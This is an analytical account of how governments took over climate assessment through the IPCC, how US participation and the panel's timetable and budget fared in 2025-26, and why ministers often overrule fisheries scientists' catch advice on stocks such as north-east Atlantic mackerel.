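American rules on the substitutes have loosened too. In 2020, Congress told the EPA to move businesses off HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The agency has since relaxed its limits on HFCs for grocery stores and other users, and NRDC has responded by suing the agency, as it did in 1984.

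## Why did governments take over climate assessment from the scientists who began it?

In the mid-1980s, a few dozen climate scientists who answered to no government began recommending a treaty that would affect the fuels almost every economy ran on. Governments responded by creating their own assessment body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). This gave scientists a permanent official audience and governments control of the schedule, the budget and the wording of the summaries.

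### Villach, Bellagio and Toronto

In October 1985, seven months after governments signed the Vienna ozone convention, 89 scientists from 29 countries met at Villach, Austria. UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation, had invited them as individuals and asked them to set aside their countries' policies. The scientists concluded that in the first half of the 21st century the world could warm more than at any time in human history. They also urged their sponsors to consider a treaty if one proved necessary.

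The science behind this advice was mostly old, but the willingness to recommend action was new. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the Villach findings with earlier assessments and found almost the same estimate, that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Climate scientists also already knew that methane, CFCs and other gases added to the warming, but the biologists and engineers at Villach were surprised to learn that, with those gases included, the equivalent of a doubling could arrive by about 2030.

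That cannot be the whole explanation. Thomas Malone had chaired a 1983 American report that took the other gases into account and still advised caution, yet at Villach he announced that he now favoured a convention. Franz thinks the ozone agreement had persuaded Malone and others that such treaties were possible.

In July 1986 the three sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each named two scientists to it. Shardul Agrawala, a former IPCC analyst, writes that the group had no clear mandate and no duty to report even to its sponsors' governing bodies (Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*). The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, a member who later chaired the IPCC, told Agrawala that it had "no money and no muscle".

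Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for workshops in 1987 in Villach, Austria, and Bellagio, Italy. Participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade, based largely on how fast tree species can migrate. They calculated that this might require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66 percent. Agrawala objects that scientists can estimate the effects of a given rate of warming, but have no special authority to decide how much warming people should tolerate.

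In June 1988, during an American heat wave, the Canadian government brought more than 300 scientists, officials, industrialists and campaigners to Toronto. Their statement, which the UN circulated as *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988), called for cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 20 percent below 1988 levels by 2005. It also proposed a fund financed partly by a levy on fossil fuels in industrialised countries.

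The 20 percent target had little to do with the Bellagio calculations. Some participants told Franz that campaigners had pushed it through. Others credited the conference's energy group, which thought efficiency could deliver half the cut and cleaner fuels the other half. According to the conference statement, stabilising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would take estimated cuts of more than 50 percent. The scientists had persuaded people to think in targets, but the number reflected what participants thought achievable.

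### Why the United States wanted an intergovernmental panel

Agrawala shows that the decision to create the IPCC came before Toronto, although the panel first met that November. WMO's executive council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" in June 1987, before the Bellagio workshop and a year before Toronto.

The American government prompted that request. After Villach, Tolba wrote to Secretary of State George Shultz urging action, and the agencies that discussed his letter disagreed. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. It also had its own assessment under way, which competed for the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first.

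With an intergovernmental assessment, the Department of Energy would get official experts, the White House would get time, and supporters of a treaty would get a process that might lead to one. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling climate policy as he had controlled ozone policy, partly because he had antagonised their allies in Latin America.

Control was clearly one motive. Allan's (2014) bibliography of climate governance quotes the view that governments created the panel to "reassert governmental control" over the science. But the United States could not have used the argument so successfully if others had not shared it. Bolin told a sceptical colleague that many developing countries would not trust an assessment unless their own scientists and officials had taken part. A group of six eminent scientists chosen by three international bodies could not meet that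 objection. The number of governments from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attending the IPCC's plenary meetings rose from 14 in 1988 to 98 in 1995.

The United States also got the chair of the working group on responses to climate change, and reportedly used it to argue that American policies were already working and no further action was urgent. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* suggests this may have helped the scientists, because governments could argue about policy there and leave alone the group assessing the physical science.

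### The rules

The IPCC now has 195 member countries (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026, *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). It does no research of its own. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess the published literature in three working groups, covering the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. The table compares this arrangement with the one it replaced.

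| | Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six scientists | 195 governments |
| Authors | Members and the experts they invited | Scientists nominated mainly by governments |
| Approval | None by governments | Governments approve summaries line by line |
| Money | Foundation grant for its main workshops | Trust fund that depends on governments |
| Schedule | Organisers decided | Governments decide by consensus |

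Hicks and Ward explain that governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's bureau (its elected leadership) can all nominate authors, and the bureau selects them. But governments elect the bureau and approve each report's outline, so they have shaped the work well before the final session. The book chapter *Politics of Approval* develops this point at length.

Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. After a further government review, delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. They accept the much longer chapters without line-by-line approval, so anyone can compare the negotiated summary with the scientists' fuller account.

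### What scientists gave up

The scientists lost the freedom to make recommendations. IPCC reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so an IPCC author could not propose a limit on warming as the Bellagio group had.

They also lost control of timing. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the climate treaty negotiations, complained that the IPCC had postponed a workshop from April to October although his delegates needed its results in August. He said the panel had "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome" because it had nourished the convention but would not feed it now that it could walk. The IPCC later began producing short technical papers in about six months. It drew them from reports that governments had already approved, which avoided another session of line-by-line approval.

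Funding was a weakness of both arrangements. The Advisory Group had almost no money, while the IPCC had a regular budget but fewer than eight professional staff in 1997. Nearly half of the IPCC's annual spending went on bringing experts from developing countries to meetings. The IPCC's dependence on governments was tolerable as long as most of them wanted its reports.

Critics most often say that line-by-line approval weakens the findings. Agrawala describes small island states pressing for stronger warnings while oil producers emphasised uncertainty. The 1990 session in Sundsvall, Sweden, ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other. He finds the summaries vaguer than the statements from Villach or Toronto, though easier to defend scientifically. He would let a large majority approve a summary, so that one or two governments could not hold it up.

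Yet governments still approved some strong statements. In 1995 they agreed that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on climate, and the chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, cited this as a reason to pursue a binding treaty. Government scrutiny also caught a problem that expert review had not fixed. Economists working on the 1995 assessment had valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones, and governments did not approve the working group's report that July. Agrawala blames a system that left authors free to ignore reviewers' objections.

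Defenders also argue that approval binds governments to the findings, since an official who has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute later. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired the treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that the panel had educated government officials and made them more willing to negotiate. He thought the 1992 climate convention would "definitely not" have happened without it. Agrawala treats Ripert as a neutral witness, but Ripert had chaired an IPCC committee.

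The commitment has limits. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on warming of 1.5°C. At the UN climate talks two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it.

Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, makes a different criticism, that the IPCC silenced its best advocates. Sherwood Rowland had publicly demanded a ban on CFCs, and in 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen linked that summer's heat to climate change. Grundmann thinks such advocacy largely subsided once the IPCC existed. In 1999 the heads of one IPCC working group told authors to answer journalists' questions about their draft with "no comment". Sceptics, some funded by industry, faced little opposition in the American media.

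Grundmann admits this is speculative, and his own counts of newspaper stories weaken it. Around the 1997 Kyoto conference, the *New York Times* ran 53 stories on the greenhouse effect, about as many as the *Financial Times* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, yet the US Senate opposed the resulting treaty.

### The five jobs up to 2024

In the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries promised to cut their emissions to 5 percent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, but the IPCC finished its third assessment that year and its fourth in 2007, when it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore. Governments approved three IPCC special reports in 2018 and 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, after the United States had announced that it would leave the 2015 Paris Agreement. The IPCC completed its sixth assessment in 2023.

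Climate change also stayed on the agenda. Governments signed conventions on biodiversity and desertification in the same period as the climate convention, but Agrawala notes that attention to those two problems soon faded, and he credits the IPCC with part of the difference. Skodvin also thinks the panel helped keep climate change before governments for 34 years. But neither Bush nor Trump in his first term left the panel, and European governments remained interested throughout. The IPCC survived hostile policy in Washington, but it has faced an American walkout and a prolonged dispute over its timetable only since 2025.

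Agencies and research institutes, not the IPCC, still do the monitoring. They have measured carbon dioxide in Hawaii and Antarctica since the late 1950s.

The panel has been more successful at setting standards than its reputation for vagueness suggests. With the OECD, it developed the methods that developed countries use to report their greenhouse gas emissions under the convention. The methods cover how to count emissions, while governments decide how much to cut. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* recounts that at Paris, governments committed to keeping warming below 2°C and invited the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C. At Bellagio, scientists had proposed the limit themselves.

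Binding behaviour has been the weakest of the five jobs. At a ministerial conference in 1989, the United States agreed that industrialised countries should stabilise carbon dioxide emissions "as soon as possible", according to the White House's *Statement on the Ministerial Conference on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change* (1989), but accepted no date. The 1992 convention contained no binding cuts, and Kyoto's cuts did not apply to the United States, which never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target. According to the American Institute of Physics' history *International Cooperation*, the IPCC's increasingly definite findings drove the Paris pledges, but avoiding catastrophe will take much more.

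### Why the ozone model did not transfer

Tolba tried to repeat his ozone strategy on climate. In 1989 he and the head of WMO formed a small task force, including legal experts from the IPCC, to work quietly on a convention before the UN General Assembly could take over. Brazil and Mexico distrusted a process that rich countries dominated and pressed for the Assembly to take charge, which it did in 1990. Tolba's adviser Peter Usher later said that climate change, unlike ozone, had been political from the start.

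Agrawala attributes the difference between ozone and climate to the central place of energy and land use in every economy, and to the lack of a group of powerful governments that already wanted a climate treaty, rather than to weaker science. He thinks the evidence on climate in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments signed the Vienna convention. Haas, in *Environment*, adds that pollution treaties are generally hard to agree because their costs fall on a few well-organised groups, while the benefits are spread among many people who are not organised. This was true of both ozone and climate, but the companies facing the costs of climate policy were far larger and more numerous.

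Oil and coal companies also had less to gain than DuPont, which could give up CFCs and sell the replacements. They would have had to give up their main product. Grundmann accepts that the climate case had no dominant producer that could have brought the others along by changing its position, but warns against assuming that ozone was easy. CFC makers also insisted that they had no affordable alternatives. In February 1987 Winfried Lang, who chaired the ozone talks, thought governments could cut CFCs by no more than 10 to 20 percent in the next decade.

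Lang's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a cut is impossible. But ozone experts proved him wrong only after the Montreal Protocol had bound companies to cuts. Climate scientists never had a comparable commitment from the United States, then the largest emitter.

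## What happened to climate assessment when the United States walked out?

American scientists kept writing for the IPCC after their government stopped taking part in February 2025. A group of universities took over nominating them from the State Department and raised money for their travel. The panel's worst trouble has come from governments that stayed. By December 2026, those governments still had not agreed when to publish the panel's next assessment, and they had come within weeks of leaving it without authority to spend its own money.

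### The walkout

In February 2025 governments met in Hangzhou, China, to agree on the outlines of the IPCC's seventh assessment. The Trump administration kept the US delegation from attending, including Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of the IPCC working group on cutting emissions. The United States had never missed an IPCC session before, according to *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which sends reporters to UN environmental talks.

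NASA then ended its contract for the staff who supported Calvin's working group and abolished the post of chief scientist, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit. For the rest of the year the State Department nominated no authors and paid for nobody's travel. American officials missed the October session in Lima, and the government contributed nothing to the panel's budget.

The administration could not remove Calvin from the IPCC, because governments had elected the panel's leaders in 2023 for the whole assessment. In Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*, the panel's chair, Jim Skea, said he saw "no route to her leaving that role". She kept helping to lead a group of 222 scientists, but without her government job and staff. This gives some support to Haas's view that posts in international bodies protect experts from changes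 at home.

On 7 January 2026 the White House issued a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC and the 1992 UN climate convention. No country had previously announced that it would leave the convention. For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, which the administration had already been doing with the IPCC for almost a year.

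A later president could reverse the exit from the IPCC more easily than the exit from the UN climate convention. The IPCC replied that taking part was voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, with or without an announcement, so the United States could return by sending a delegation. Leaving the convention takes a year from written notice, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, which approved the treaty by 92 to 0 in 1992.

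### The Academic Alliance

Observer organisations may nominate IPCC authors, and several American universities were already observers. In March 2025 ten of them, including Princeton, Yale, Rutgers and the College of the Atlantic, formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, hosts it. The organisers opened a web portal for candidates before it was clear whether the State Department would act by the IPCC's deadline.

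AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* puts the Alliance's nominations that April at 284, though the Alliance later gave the figure as 282. The IPCC received 3,771 nominations worldwide, according to Earth System Governance, a research network. *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the IPCC approved 63 American scientists as authors. If all 63 came through the Alliance, about 22 percent of its candidates succeeded, compared with about 18 percent of all candidates. Some may have had other sponsors, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the IPCC penalized candidates for lacking their government's support.

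American authors also needed travel funding, because the panel covers these costs only for authors from developing countries. AGU and the Alliance raised money for the Americans, and several philanthropies contributed. Skea said this kind of support had allowed the five Americans writing a special report on cities to attend meetings in person rather than online. In December 2025 the Alliance nominated another 33 people for a report on methods for counting carbon removal. It has also run public webinars on how to review IPCC drafts.

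The Alliance could do much less for government scientists. Its chair, Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, said the number of federal scientists willing to stand "dropped precipitously" because they felt they could not take the role. NOAA had eight authors in the last assessment and has only one in the current one, who retired in April 2025, according to the IPCC's listing. As the ozone case showed, NOAA and NASA employ many of the people who run the instruments, so the panel lost some of those who know the measurements best.

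### How many American authors are left?

The largest reported drop in American participation is from 210 scientists in the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, to 46 in the seventh. Inside Climate News took both numbers from the panel's records but did not explain how the panel arrived at them. Other counts give different totals because they include different people.

| Number | Assessment | Whom it covers | Source |
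|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | Fifth | US scientists, basis unexplained | Inside Climate News |
| 74 | Sixth | US authors among 721, listed by nationality | Carbon Brief |
| 46 | Seventh | "American researchers" on the three main reports, basis unexplained | Inside Climate News |
| 55 | Seventh | Authors of the three main reports who work at US institutions, whatever their citizenship | Carbon Brief |
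| 63 | Seventh | US scientists approved as authors | Harvey and Schonhardt |
| More than 70 | Seventh | US citizens and US-based experts in any IPCC role, including review editors and committee members | AGU |

The fall from 210 to 46 is a poor measure of the walkout's effect. Carbon Brief found only 74 American authors in the sixth assessment, so if the 210 is comparable at all, most of the drop came before 2025. The closest comparison is between that 74 and the current 55, which would be a loss of about a quarter. Tandon (2025) reached the figure of 55 by counting where each author works, in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*. McElwee says the American total was as high as in the previous cycle, which is true only on the broadest counts.

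Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. The IPCC has been trying for years to recruit more authors from poorer countries, and 42 percent now work at institutions in the global south, the highest share yet. McElwee said she was not worried about having fewer Americans, "because it's made space for other folks". Britain, with 59 authors, now has more than the United States.

### What the universities could not replace

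The Alliance can put people on the author teams, but it cannot sit in the plenary, where governments make decisions. The panel decides by consensus rather than by vote, so the United States gave up the power to speak for a position and to withhold agreement, along with its part in approving the summaries line by line. McElwee thought this was against American interests. Robert Kopp, also of Rutgers, was less sure that it mattered, since the administration was not going to negotiate on climate anyway.

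American absence may have made the panel's work easier. Jake Schmidt of the NRDC argued that Trump's delegates to the UN climate talks "would have only messed things up". Trump's first administration had refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. But Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, pointed out that the United States had often brokered compromises in the UN talks. A hostile delegation would have been unlikely to do that, so the effect of American absence depends on which American government would otherwise have taken part.

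The loss of money was easier to measure. The United States gave the IPCC about $1.8 million in 2024, while Germany, the next largest donor, gave $383,000. Over the panel's history, the United States has given about $67 million, around 30 percent of all voluntary contributions. When the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, other governments made up the difference. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover the American share of the UN climate convention secretariat's core budget, usually about 22 percent.

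The IPCC has been slower to recover this time. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, the head of UNEP warned that spending from the panel's trust fund had exceeded contributions for several years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). The US withdrawal therefore does not fully explain the shortfall. Skea still thought the panel had enough money to finish its planned reports by 2029, and said in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that he had no "existential angst" about funding. By December he was calling the situation existential, because governments could not agree on a budget.

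### The governments that stayed

The dispute behind the budget crisis began while the United States was still attending. In January 2024, governments meeting in Istanbul agreed to complete the seventh assessment's final synthesis in 2029 but could not agree on dates for the three working group reports that come before it. They failed again in Sofia later that year, then in Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa. They have now spent more than three years trying to settle the timeline. The longest this took in any of the six earlier assessments was one year and eleven months, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff.

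Governments disagree about whether all three reports should be finished in time for the second global stocktake, which ends at a UN summit in November 2028. The stocktake is a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that governments hold every five years. Many rich countries, small island states and least developed countries want all the reports before then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want a slower schedule, which would put the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions into 2029.

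Supporters of the faster schedule argue that the Paris Agreement tells governments to use the best available science, and that the IPCC supplied it for the first stocktake. Bill Hare of Climate Analytics, a research institute that supports that schedule, says IPCC authors took part in the stocktake's workshops and rebutted governments that claimed to be doing enough. Skea has pointed to a rule that the panel should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible. Saint Kitts and Nevis argued that the schedule was not rushed, because this assessment includes fewer special reports than the last one, and Luxembourg added that the pandemic had slowed the last one.

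Those who want a slower timetable say poorer countries need time to take part. On a faster schedule, reviews of different reports would overlap, and ministries with few staff would struggle to read them all. Researchers in those countries also face more obstacles to publishing, so an early cut-off date would leave out more of their work. Kenya's IPCC coordinator, Patricia Nying'uro, made this argument. India and Saudi Arabia also object in principle to fitting the panel's work to the Paris timetable, because that work serves more purposes than the stocktake. Bomzan (2026), writing for an advocacy group sympathetic to this camp, notes in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that a task group looked at aligning the two cycles during the previous assessment and ended in deadlock.

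It is difficult to say how much of the resistance to the faster schedule is sincere. In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, a former IPCC author called it a "clear tactic" to play down climate science. Kari de Pryck, who studies the panel at the University of Geneva, said that "clearly, there is obstruction", but also that some of the comments on inclusion were legitimate. Climate Analytics (2025) reports that most of the poorest countries support the faster schedule, on the view that dedicated effort improves inclusion more than delay does. Their support is evidence against the argument that the faster schedule mainly hurts poor countries.

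But the slower camp was sometimes willing to discuss the timeline. In Bangkok, Skea left it off the draft agenda because he saw no flexibility. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia and Kenya were among the countries that insisted on discussing it, while Germany, France and Canada supported his plan to handle it informally. Saudi Arabia warned that putting the question off until October risked a session with no approved budget, which is what happened.

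In Addis Ababa, Skea presented three possible timelines on the first day. By the day before the session was due to end, delegates had seven, which they reduced to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
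| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The two camps' proposed dates for the last report are about ten months apart. No option would deliver all three reports before the stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028, so even the fastest would mainly inform the final, political phase. Matti Goldberg, a former climate convention official, thought publication in 2028 was already rather late, but expected it to still increase pressure on governments to promise stronger action.

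Skea suspended the session on Friday 16 October without a decision on the timeline or the budget. By then the meeting had overrun and many delegations from least developed countries and small island states had left, Varadhan (2026) reported for Reuters in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*. Scientists working on the assessment published an open letter about the funding and the timetable, according to Berwyn (2026) in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

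The argument over the budget had become an argument over the timeline. Until then the panel had approved one year's work at a time, which was possible because the rival schedules hardly differed in the early years. They diverge during 2027, when each requires different author meetings and review periods, so some governments opposed budget proposals that seemed to favour the other side's dates. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an approved budget the secretariat may not use "the money it has", even for author meetings. Donors could not have fixed this, because a failure to agree would have frozen all contributions, while the American withdrawal had removed only one.

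Governments resumed online on 1 December and early on 4 December agreed on a 2027 budget that Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting describes as partial. Skea called it a "severe compromise". They put off the timeline again, to a March session in Singapore. The IPCC said work on all its planned reports could continue, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called this optimistic and even "misleading". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) adds that, from what its journalists had heard, the decision allows work only until the Singapore session.

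The process has been hard on countries that both camps say they want to include. More than 30 African governments had warned that unreliable power and internet connections would keep them out of an online session, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. In Hangzhou, the smallest delegations left before the final decisions.

Skea had said that the reports could appear in time for the stocktake only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. They have not, and because decisions require consensus, governments that prefer a later date may get it by prolonging the argument.

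### The National Climate Assessment

Congress also requires the government to publish its own National Climate Assessment every few years, and it draws partly on the IPCC's work. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the hundreds of scientists who were writing the next one. It has since invited several people who reject mainstream climate science to write it. In July the Department of Energy published a separate climate report that scientists have widely discredited.

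The law helped the experts much less here than the Clean Air Act had in the ozone case. Congress still requires a national assessment, but the administration chooses its authors and could end up publishing its own view under an established name.

Two scientific societies, AGU and the American Meteorological Society, responded by jointly publishing a collection of papers to update the cancelled assessment. Other scientists organised a reply to the Energy Department's report. These efforts get current research into print, and the government cannot edit them. But a collection of papers is less useful than a joint assessment, because a city engineer sizing a storm drain, for example, would have to compare the papers without help. The societies also cannot require federal agencies to consider them.

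Many of the same American scientists were involved in both the IPCC and the domestic effort, which makes the two useful to compare. Other governments were still running the IPCC, which had its own rules, reviewers and audience, whereas the government the scientists were trying to get around at home had controlled the whole process.

### The five jobs since 2025

Emissions monitoring has suffered. In 2025 the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, failed to submit its annual emissions report to the UN. Robbie Andrew, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, thinks outside groups can get close to the official carbon dioxide figure using energy statistics. That works only while the government's Energy Information Administration keeps publishing those statistics. Emissions from farming and land use, and of gases other than carbon dioxide, are far harder to estimate from outside.

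International assessment has continued. In early 2026 Skea said the dispute had not held up the science, and the writing teams for the three main reports had held their first joint meeting in December 2025. The universities kept Americans on those teams, but they could not affect when the reports will come out. A report that comes out too late for the decision it was meant to inform fails Haas's test of relevance, however good it is. The official US national assessment stopped, and nothing of equal standing has replaced it.

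The issue has stayed on the agenda, mostly because the Paris Agreement fixes the date of the stocktake. If the IPCC's reports are late, governments can use other material, including UNEP's yearly reports on the gap between promised and necessary emissions cuts, and the International Energy Agency's analysis. De Pryck notes that governments submitted many such sources last time. Hare worries that without the IPCC, "so-called science" will get into the stocktake too.

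Governments have made more progress on setting standards than their public quarrels suggest. In Lima, they could not agree on a timeline, but they agreed on the contents of the methods report on carbon removal, and they plan another on short-lived pollutants for 2027. The work is technical and does not commit anyone to cutting emissions. The Alliance can still nominate American experts for it.

The scientists could not control what their government did. It left the Paris Agreement, cancelled $4 billion in promised climate finance and announced that it would leave the convention. In 2025 the administration also threatened countries with tariffs, and negotiators with the loss of visa rights, if they backed a plan to cut shipping emissions. The plan was before the International Maritime Organization, a UN body that the United States has not said it will leave. Governments there failed to reach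 consensus and delayed it.

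## Why is fisheries scientists' advice so often overruled?

Few expert networks are better placed to influence policy than fisheries scientists. Governments around the North Atlantic pay them to count fish and ask them every year how many tonnes boats can safely catch, but ministers often allow more. Ministers have usually overruled the scientists when following their advice would have immediately cost an organised fleet money. The scientists have had more success when the fleet had little left to lose or faced a worse penalty for ignoring them.

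### From survey to catch limit

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) has coordinated marine science from Copenhagen since 1902. It advises the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland and others on how much their boats can catch from each stock, a population of fish that breeds largely on its own.

Fisheries scientists base their advice on regular surveys of the fish or their eggs, done the same way each time by research ships, and on records of the size and age of the fish that boats bring ashore. They use a model to estimate how many fish of each age must have been in the sea to produce these data. From this they estimate the spawning stock (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) and the fishing mortality rate, *F* (how fast boats remove fish). If fishing were the only cause of death, boats would take a share 1 − exp(−*F*) of the fish in a year.

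Scientists then compare these estimates with reference points. For mackerel in the north-east Atlantic, the Icelandic Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel* gives three:

- A lower limit of 3.07 million tonnes of spawning fish, the smallest spawning stock that has produced plenty of young in the past.
- A trigger level of 4.12 million tonnes, below which scientists advise fishing less hard. It equals the lower limit multiplied by exp(1.65 × 0.179), where 0.179 measures the uncertainty in the stock estimate.
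- A fishing rate of *F* = 0.191, which aims at the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that boats can take year after year, without much risk of pushing the stock below the lower limit.

The forecast for 2025 put the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes and fishing mortality (*F*) at 0.29, meaning that boats were taking about a quarter of the fish in the main age groups. Even a healthy stock could sustain only about 17 percent. ICES therefore looked for a catch that would give the stock a 50 percent chance of being back above the lower limit by 2027.

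In the EU, the European Commission proposes a total allowable catch for each stock, and national fisheries ministers decide, mostly in December. For stocks shared with Britain, Norway or other countries, the EU has to negotiate with them first. EU law required ministers to bring fishing down to sustainable rates by 2020 at the latest, but they also weigh jobs and incomes.

Each EU country gets a fixed percentage of each catch limit, so a minister who wants more fish for the home fleet has to push up the total. A minister who accepts a cut faces angry skippers that winter, while the benefit comes years later and much of it goes to other countries' boats.

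### How often do governments exceed the advice?

Britain's fisheries laboratory, Cefas, checks every year whether catch limits follow scientific advice. In *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) checked 79 limits that Britain negotiates with the EU, Norway and other neighbours. They asked whether each limit, or the sum of the limits where several cover one stock, was at or below the catch ICES advised. Where the area a limit covers does not match the stock's range, they also failed the limit if countries had together caught more than ICES advised in at least two of the last three years, unless governments had agreed on measures to stop this.

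By this test, 27 limits were in line with the advice in 2020. The number rose to 36 in 2024 and 2025, then fell to 31 for 2026, or 39 percent.

The test is strict, so it overstates how often ministers ignored the advice. The 2026 limits for ling, a relative of cod, were in line with the advice but failed the test because boats had caught too much in each of the three years to 2024. Two limits for sole failed because a new clause let boats catch 36 tonnes of one area's quota in a neighbouring area. The pollack limit looks more like a political choice. ICES advised a total catch of 3,310 tonnes, including fish that anglers catch. Governments set aside 993 tonnes for anglers and gave the remaining 2,317 to commercial boats, although anglers had recently caught an average of about 1,559 tonnes a year.

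ICES uses simpler, precautionary rules for stocks with too little data for its full method. Only 3 of the 20 catch limits based on those rules passed, compared with 28 of the 59 based on the full method. Ministers may find weaker science easier to set aside, but limits for poorly studied stocks may also fail for other reasons, such as past overfishing.

The EU follows the advice more often when it does not have to negotiate with others. The European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025) reports that 81 percent of the 2026 limits for Atlantic stocks managed only by the EU are in line with the advice. This is the Commission's own count, and it uses a different method from the Cefas test. The environmental groups' *Joint NGO Answer Public Consultation Fishing Opportunities for 2026* (FishSec, 2025) complains that political decisions routinely undermine the law,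 and argues that the ICES advice is itself not cautious enough.

Advice has still had an effect over the long run. In the north-east Atlantic and the Baltic, the share of stocks important to the EU that were being overfished fell from 67.5 percent in 2003 to 31 percent in 2024. Ministers sometimes set catch limits below what scientists advise. In October 2026 they raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71 percent, less than scientists would have allowed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026).

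### Mackerel

Mackerel pass through the waters of the EU, Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, and Russian boats fish for them too. These governments have struggled to agree on how to divide the catch, so each has set its own quota. As a result, catches averaged 39 percent above the scientific advice over 15 years, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*.

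In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, down from 576,958 tonnes the year before. ICES (2025) attributed the 70 percent cut to the decline of the stock, the lower fishing rate needed to rebuild it, and a periodic overhaul of the assessment, called a benchmark, that had changed scientists' view of the stock. Fishing organisations attacked the science, and FiskerForum quoted one complaint that "absurdly cautious assumptions have prevailed over hard evidence". They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the scientists were not entirely united either. PelAC (2026), a statement by a council of fishing and other groups that advises the EU, refers to conflicting recommendations within the ICES process.

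That November, most members of the commission that regulates fishing in the north-east Atlantic's international waters opposed an EU proposal to follow the advice, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes, 71 percent above the ICES figure.

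The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* gives those four a combined 79.45 percent of the total. Russia set its own share at 67,548 tonnes, or about 22.5 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). So the five countries had claimed slightly more than the whole limit, without counting any catch by boats from the EU or Greenland. In August 2026 the other members of the regional commission capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred their own vessels from refuelling boats that exceeded it.

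ICES then doubled its advised catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, because it now estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), a spokesman for Scottish mackerel catchers and processors said the improvement "vindicates" the governments' decision on the 2026 limit. It doesn't vindicate that decision, at least not yet. When governments chose the limit, the best estimate of the stock was below the level at which breeding might fail. The stock is still well short of the 4.12 million tonne trigger, and lower catches would presumably have left it larger.

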